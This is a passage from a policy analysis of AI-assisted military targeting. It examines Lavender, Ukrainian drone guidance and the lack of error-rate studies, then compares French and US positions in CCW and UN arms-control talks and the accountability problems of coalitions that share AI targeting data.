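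Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the result afterwards, rather than whether a person or a machine decides. He also said that armed forces rarely ask for features that would prevent civilian harm, so developers do not provide them.

### Lavender and approval in seconds

Israel's war in Gaza raised the different concern that people might approve a machine's suggestions without examining them. In April 2024 the magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call published accounts from six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers about a system called Lavender. The officers said it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

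The officers also said the army had checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found the system about 90% accurate. If that rate applied to the whole list, the system would have wrongly marked about 3,700 of the people on it. Checking each person's sex would have caught few of those errors.

The Israeli military denied that it used an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for combining intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives whom soldiers could attack. It said analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that it met the conditions of international law.

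Kahn and colleagues write that early reports were "likely incorrect" in saying that operators had only seconds to decide. Citing a later Washington Post investigation, they argue that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted under Israel's rules of engagement. That would place the problem higher in the chain of command. If commanders accept a one-in-ten chance that a name is wrong, an analyst can follow every instruction carefully and still approve many wrongful attacks.

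The campaign group Article 36's *AI-based targeting in armed conflict* argues that AI targeting has so far led to more attacks "with scant human evaluation", and calls on states to stop using AI to generate targets. The officers' accounts support that description, but they came from a few anonymous people, and the military disputes them. No independent investigator is known to have compared Lavender's list with the people killed in strikes. The accuracy figure also can't be compared with human performance, because nobody has published how often Israeli analysts wrongly identified people as militants without the system.

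### Drone guidance in Ukraine

The best-known figures for machine accuracy in combat come from Ukraine, where both sides use small drones that a pilot steers by video. Jamming often breaks the radio link during the last few hundred metres, so developers have added software that keeps the drone on course towards a target the pilot has already selected on screen.

In a March 2025 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Kateryna Bondar wrote that such guidance raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to around 70–80%. Forces could then destroy a target with one or two drones instead of eight or nine. The 10–20% figure is plausible, since the British institute RUSI reported in February 2025 that 60–80% of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to reach their targets.

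These are field estimates, not results from a controlled trial. Units may save the better drones for important targets or give them to their best pilots, and the benefit will vary with jamming and weather. The figures also do not describe the typical drone at the time. The Institute for the Study of War titled its June 2025 paper on Russian and Ukrainian efforts *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*.

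More importantly, the figures measure hits, not correct identifications. Suppose pilots launch 1,000 drones and mistakenly aim 20 of them at civilian vehicles. If 15% of the drones hit, they will strike about three civilian vehicles and 147 military targets. If guidance raises the hit rate to 75%, they will strike about 15 civilian vehicles and 735 military targets. The drones hit five times as many targets, but the proportion of wrongful strikes is the same.

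A person selects the target, so these drones are only semi-autonomous and give little support to Work's hypothesis. They do support the more modest claim that software can carry out a person's decision more reliably than a pilot with a failing radio link can.

A Ukrainian drone developer said the Minab strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare: an accurate weapon does not help if somebody has chosen the wrong target (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*).

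### The comparison nobody has published

No known published study has measured the error rates of soldiers alone, software alone and soldiers using that software on the same realistic targets. The West Point experiment tested people who were given advice, but it used simple pictures of aircraft and made-up advice. The Air Force compared people against software but scored plans, and the Ukrainian figures measure hits rather than error rates.

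Comparing soldiers with software on footage from past conflicts would help to test Work's hypothesis. Testing the value of human approval would also require soldiers to judge some cases with the software's help, under the time limits they face in combat. The footage should include decoys, people surrendering and buildings whose use had changed. The researchers would have to count wrongful attacks separately from missed threats, because a system could avoid all wrongful attacks by never firing.

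The software's mistakes would need to be as rare in the study as they are in service, which makes the study expensive. If the software misidentifies one target in 100, researchers need 20,000 decisions to observe 200 mistakes. If soldiers catch half, 100 wrongful attacks remain. A small trial might include no mistakes, which would make the soldiers' approval look perfect.

Armed forces have most of the necessary data but keep it secret. In Las Vegas, the Air Force used unclassified approximations of its real data because clearing new software to handle the classified version could have taken months. An army could run the study internally and publish only the error rates, though an enemy might learn something from those too.

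Without such a study, each side can choose its own standard of comparison. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), an article in a national security journal, argues that critics of autonomous weapons misunderstand the legal duty of distinction and define the weapons too broadly. Article 36 responds to such arguments by saying that imagined benefits should not outweigh the harm to civilians in real conflicts. Error rates would show whether the person approving a machine's choice of target prevents any deaths, though they would not settle whether a machine may ever choose a human target.

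## France and the United States in coalitions and arms control talks

Diplomats have had to discuss rules for autonomous weapons without the error rates that could test Robert Work's hypothesis, because no army has published them. Their main forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 states parties that restricts or bans weapons considered excessively injurious or indiscriminate. Its members have added five protocols on particular weapons, such as blinding lasers, the latest in 2003. They meet in Geneva and decide by consensus, which in practice gives every state a veto.

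France raised the issue of autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in 2013, and informal talks began the next year. France and the United States both accept that the law of war applies in full, and both want to keep weapons that can attack without a person approving each shot. They disagree mainly on whether a new treaty is needed.

### The French two-tier proposal

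In 2017 France and Germany suggested a political declaration without legal force. France's next major proposal, *Possible consensus recommendations in relation to the clarification, consideration and development* (2021), came five months after the Defence Ethics Committee's opinion on autonomy and drew on it. The proposal would divide lethal autonomous weapons into two classes and treat each differently.

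Under the proposal, states would commit not to develop, acquire or use "fully" autonomous lethal weapons, meaning weapons that set their own objectives or change their mission framework without human validation. France argued that there could be no lasting assurance that such weapons would comply with humanitarian law. The committee had also wanted France to refuse to export them, but the proposal does not mention exports.

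Each state would adopt its own measures for "partially" autonomous weapons, including legal reviews throughout a weapon's life, testing, safeguards against misuse, training and a clear chain of responsibility. People would always define the rules of engagement and a precise framework for the mission, and "make critical decisions over the use of force". France did not explain how that last phrase fits with its definition of these weapons, under which commanders can assign engagement to the machine.

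The second tier would give states a common list of topics but let each state set its own standards. One country could test a munition for a year against decoys and civilian vehicles, another could test it for a week on an empty range, and both could claim to comply.

France has since become firmer about the legal form. In November 2024, Le Gall's written question to the government, *Position de la France concernant les systèmes d'armes autonomes*, asked what it would do to obtain a treaty. The foreign ministry replied that France supported negotiating a binding protocol to the CCW with the two-tier approach, and that it had submitted proposals with Germany, Italy, Norway and three other countries. The substance of France's position had hardly changed, as its *Document de travail* (2024), presented in Geneva that month, still proposed a ban only on weapons outside all human subordination,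 with national measures for the rest.

### The American case for existing law

The United States argues that humanitarian law already forbids the worst autonomous weapons, because it prohibits any weapon that cannot be directed at a military target. In 2023 the country and six allies, including Britain and Japan, submitted draft articles that spelled out what existing law forbids, such as autonomous weapons designed to attack civilians. The articles also listed precautions for other autonomous weapons, including limits on targets, duration and area. Much of this resembles the French committee's position.

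A Pentagon spokesperson said in May 2025 that "we have not been convinced that existing law is insufficient", according to *Nations meet at UN for killer robot talks as regulation lags* (2025), a Reuters report carried by Cyprus Mail. The spokesperson added that autonomous weapons might pose less risk to civilians than conventional ones. The Pentagon was now using this claim, which is close to Work's hypothesis, as an argument against new rules.

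The United States is right that new weapons are still subject to the law of war. But existing law does not specify how much an officer must know about a target before launching a weapon that will select it, or how long the officer can rely on that knowledge. States answer these questions differently, and a treaty could give them a common answer.

A treaty on the French model would probably have required the United States to give up few weapons. The loitering munition confined to one valley would have remained legal, and Directive 3000.09 already requires much of what France wanted in its second tier. The larger loss would have been flexibility, since the Pentagon could not rewrite a treaty as it can its own directive.

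### Four votes at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly has also addressed the subject every year since 2023 in non-binding resolutions. The votes below are from its First Committee, which deals with disarmament.

| Year | For | Against | Abstaining | France | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | For | For |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | For | For |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | For | Against |
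| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Not among the opponents | Against |

The first resolution, which Austria tabled with 43 co-sponsors (ICRC, 2024), stressed the urgency of the problem. The second set up consultations in New York. By 29 October 2026 the committee was calling on CCW members to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The five countries that opposed this were the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel, according to Løvold (2026) in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*.

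The American vote changed after President Trump returned to office in January 2025. The change of government probably mattered more than the resolutions' increasing demands, since the 2026 text still left open whether the instrument would be binding.

France also had reservations about the New York consultations. The ministry told Le Gall that they must not duplicate or weaken the Geneva talks, and that Russia would use them as a pretext to paralyse the Geneva talks further.

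### The review conference of November 2026

A group of government experts had a mandate to draft elements of an instrument, "without prejudging its nature", by the end of 2026, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS in March 2026*. Le Poidevin reported for Reuters that on 4 September diplomats doubted they would agree on anything, because of American and Russian opposition. The next day all 128 states accepted a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

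Seven states then tried to turn that text into a treaty. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 to produce a draft protocol, according to *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026). Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee, suggested a slower timetable, with 15 days in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028.

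The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November, and Russia blocked its agenda on the first day. A clear majority initially backed a binding protocol by 2028. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026), who supports a treaty, gives the fullest account of how they failed to get it. On Friday the "protocol" became a "framework protocol", a term few delegates seemed to understand, and overnight it became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the text still contained "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three both had been removed.

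The experts have 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". States will decide whether to make it binding only after the experts have drafted it, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). This is a small step from the experts' earlier task of drafting elements of an instrument, though Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called it a "significant step forward". The Swiss news agency's report, which Blick published as *A Genève, 128 Etats posent les bases d'un cadre* (2026), described a binding agreement as out of reach for now.

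The United States argued for voluntary norms and helped weaken the text during the week, and headlines blamed it together with Russia. But according to Løvold, Russia forced the last concessions, so it is hard to tell whether the United States would have blocked a negotiating mandate alone. France kept the talks in the forum it prefers but did not get the protocol it had said it wanted.

### States and campaigners who want wider bans

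In August 2026 the UN and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) renewed their call for a treaty banning autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026). Neither France nor the United States accepts a ban on all autonomous weapons that target people.

In June, the ICRC (2026) had urged states to launch negotiations on a protocol at the review conference. Afterwards it said it regretted that they had not. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. That is a majority of the CCW's members, but not all 98 necessarily want the wider bans. France's proposal for a protocol would count as support for a binding instrument.

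French critics make a similar complaint about definitions. An amendment by the left-wing party La France insoumise, published by the Assemblée nationale, cites a declaration on human control that France and about thirty other countries joined at the 2025 Paris AI summit. The amendment describes the declaration as a commitment never to use lethal autonomous weapons. If France applies its own narrow definition of these weapons, it can keep that commitment and still field the munition in the valley.

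Many supporters of a treaty now want to negotiate it outside the CCW. States did this for the treaties on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. France joined both, but the United States and Russia joined neither. Pribetich, the French deputy behind the 2026 resolution, argues that a treaty with enough members can influence arms manufacturers and military doctrine even in countries that stay out.

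The French foreign ministry replies that only the CCW includes the states capable of building these weapons. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left the mine treaty because they fear Russia, which gives the ministry's caution some support. But the CCW decides by consensus, so Russia can block any rules France supports there. If the experts' work ends in another veto in 2028, France will have to choose between a treaty without the main military powers and no treaty.

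### Declarations without legal force

The United States was more willing to make political commitments in February 2023, when it launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at a summit in The Hague. By the end of 2024, nearly 60 states had endorsed it, including France. They agreed to review the legality of military AI, have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, train personnel to recognise automation bias, and build systems that can be switched off when they behave in unintended ways. These measures resemble those in Directive 3000.09, so they added little to existing US policy.

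An early version also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The final text, issued that November, left this out.

The declaration's current status is unclear. A government can stop applying a political declaration without formally withdrawing from it. Washington's conduct at the next summits suggests how much its attitude has changed.

The Hague meeting was the first in a series on responsible AI in the military domain, known as REAIM. The 2023 and 2024 summits each produced a text that about 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed. China endorsed only the first. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration on the day, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. The 20 principles they accepted include human responsibility for AI-powered weapons,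 clear chains of command, risk assessments and robust testing.

A later list in the *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, names 45 countries, including France, Germany, Britain, Ukraine and Turkey but not the United States or China.

The principles themselves do not explain the American refusal very well. The opening paragraph of REAIM (2026) describes how military AI can protect civilians and improve decisions, much as American officials do. Several participants told Waldersee (2026, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*) that tension between the United States and its European allies made some other countries hesitate to sign. France and the United States therefore still agree on many practices but no longer commit to them jointly.

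### French sensors and an American target list

Allied forces will often start by sharing data and share robots only later. France told the UN in its *Contribution FR rapport SGNU A/RES/79/239* that military AI extends well beyond lethal autonomous weapons, to decision support and "collaborative combat" among other uses. Even an ambitious Geneva treaty on autonomous weapons might therefore not cover AI used to draw up target lists.

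French and American artillery can already exchange digital requests for fire through the multinational Artillery Systems Cooperation Activities programme, so a soldier from one country can find a target for another country's guns.

Suppose a French brigade is fighting under an American corps. DeMAIA, the French detection software, marks a vehicle beside a barn and gives it a 60% chance of being an enemy rocket launcher. The Griffon's crew would normally take that score as a reason to look again. But the detection also goes automatically to an American decision support system, which combines it with a radio intercept from the same area and places the vehicle seventh on a list of 40 targets. An American officer approves the list, and an American battery fires on the vehicle, which is actually a combine harvester, killing two farm workers.

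Each country may have followed its own review rules, yet nobody had to test how well the American system interprets French detections. France did not develop or acquire the American software, so its Article 36 duty would probably not cover it. American lawyers would have reviewed the rockets. Directive 3000.09 would not require a senior review of the target list, because an officer selected the targets and the software only recommended them.

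The French committee's call for end-to-end legal reviews would help here if the ministry treated the whole arrangement as a French method of warfare. French reviewers would then need to know how the American software weighs a 60% score, and Washington might not tell them. The two armies could instead run a joint trial before deployment, feeding French images through both systems and counting the wrong targets. That would show the combined error rate without either side sharing its code.

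If French guns fired, France's duty to review the method would be much clearer. A French officer would also have to take precautions before attacking, regardless of who had compiled the list. The officer could invoke the right to disagree with a machine, which the committee defended in a 2025 opinion that American officers cannot rely on.

### Who answers for the mistake

The United States would be the first to answer for the strike on the harvester, because its officer approved it and its soldiers carried it out. A mistaken strike is not always a violation, so investigators would ask whether the Americans did everything feasible to verify the target, which might have included looking at the French video.

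Under international law, a state shares responsibility when it helps another state commit a wrongful act and knows the circumstances. One report from France sent in good faith would not meet that test. The case against France would be stronger if the American system had already mistaken two harvesters for launchers and France kept sending it detections.

The allies also disagree about the wider duty in the Geneva Conventions to "ensure respect" for their rules. The ICRC interprets this duty as including reasonable steps to prevent violations by partners, but Washington does not accept that it has a legal duty to take such steps. A French legal adviser might therefore feel obliged to ask for the American system's error rate, while an American colleague might see no obligation to provide it.

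Pribetich warned that autonomy could divide responsibility among programmers, manufacturers, commanders, operators, politicians and states. In a coalition, most of these parties exist in each country, and each government can keep its own records secret. The partners' exposure to international prosecution also differs, because France belongs to the International Criminal Court and the United States does not.

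Even without AI, a country in a coalition may have to explain a strike on a target that it could not examine properly itself. This happened to the Netherlands after a Dutch F-16 bombed an Islamic State bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, in June 2015 and the explosion killed at least 70 civilians. The target had come through the American-led coalition. The Dutch government did not publicly acknowledge its part until 2019. In January 2025 a Dutch commission under the former minister Winnie Sorgdrager concluded that the Netherlands had relied too heavily on information from the United States.

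As a partial remedy, many coalitions already appoint national "red card holders", officers who can stop their own country's forces from carrying out attacks that would break its law or policy. In the harvester case, France would have to negotiate a broader veto, covering American strikes based on French data. The officer would also need time to check the targets. At ten minutes each, a list of 40 would take six hours and forty minutes, and a real rocket launcher would have moved by then.

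### Maven in NATO and control of French data

In March 2025 NATO bought software of this kind for Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's missions from Mons in Belgium. The software is a version of Maven, the Palantir system that US forces later used in Iran. NATO completed the purchase six months after defining its requirement, which was unusually fast for the alliance.

France rejoined NATO's integrated military command in 2009, so French officers at the headquarters may have to work with Maven's recommendations. The purchase does not oblige French units to install Maven, but a French brigade under NATO command could receive targets from it or supply it with data. The harvester problem would then concern France even if France never bought the software.

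France seems to want a sovereign alternative to Palantir but will use an American product when it considers the need urgent. The armed forces ministry was already developing Artemis.IA, a national platform for analysing large amounts of data, with the French companies Thales and Atos. Yet the domestic intelligence service, the DGSI, has used Palantir since 2016 and renewed its contract in December 2025.

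The fear of dependence is reasonable. In March 2025 the United States suspended intelligence sharing with Ukraine for about a week during a political dispute. A French force that could find targets only through an American system would be exposed to the same pressure. There was a related risk in the dispute with Anthropic, when the US government ordered its agencies to abandon a supplier within hours. Allies using the same product would have had no say in that decision.

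France can reduce this dependence by agreeing on common data formats while keeping its own software. It already has a closer arrangement with Belgium, which is buying Griffons and Jaguars and the French command system that connects them. French and Belgian units should work together easily, but in this case Belgium relies on a foreign supplier.

France has to decide how much data to share with the United States. If it shares only the position and type of a detected vehicle, it protects its sensors and keeps American companies from training their models on French video. But the American officer then sees only a symbol and cannot check the image behind it. Sending the video makes the strike safer but gives up some control over the data. A workable compromise would be to send an image, a confidence score and an expiry time with each proposed target, and to forbid the recipient to keep the image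 for training. France would still depend on the United States to obey that condition.

French forces could also check every Maven recommendation on a national system before firing. That would preserve French judgement over French weapons, but it would make French forces slower than their allies, and a coalition commander short of time could give the mission to other forces. A precedent is the Kosovo war of 1999, when France objected to some targets in Serbia. The United States planned many of its stealth aircraft and cruise missile strikes outside NATO's shared schedule, which gave its allies less opportunity to object.
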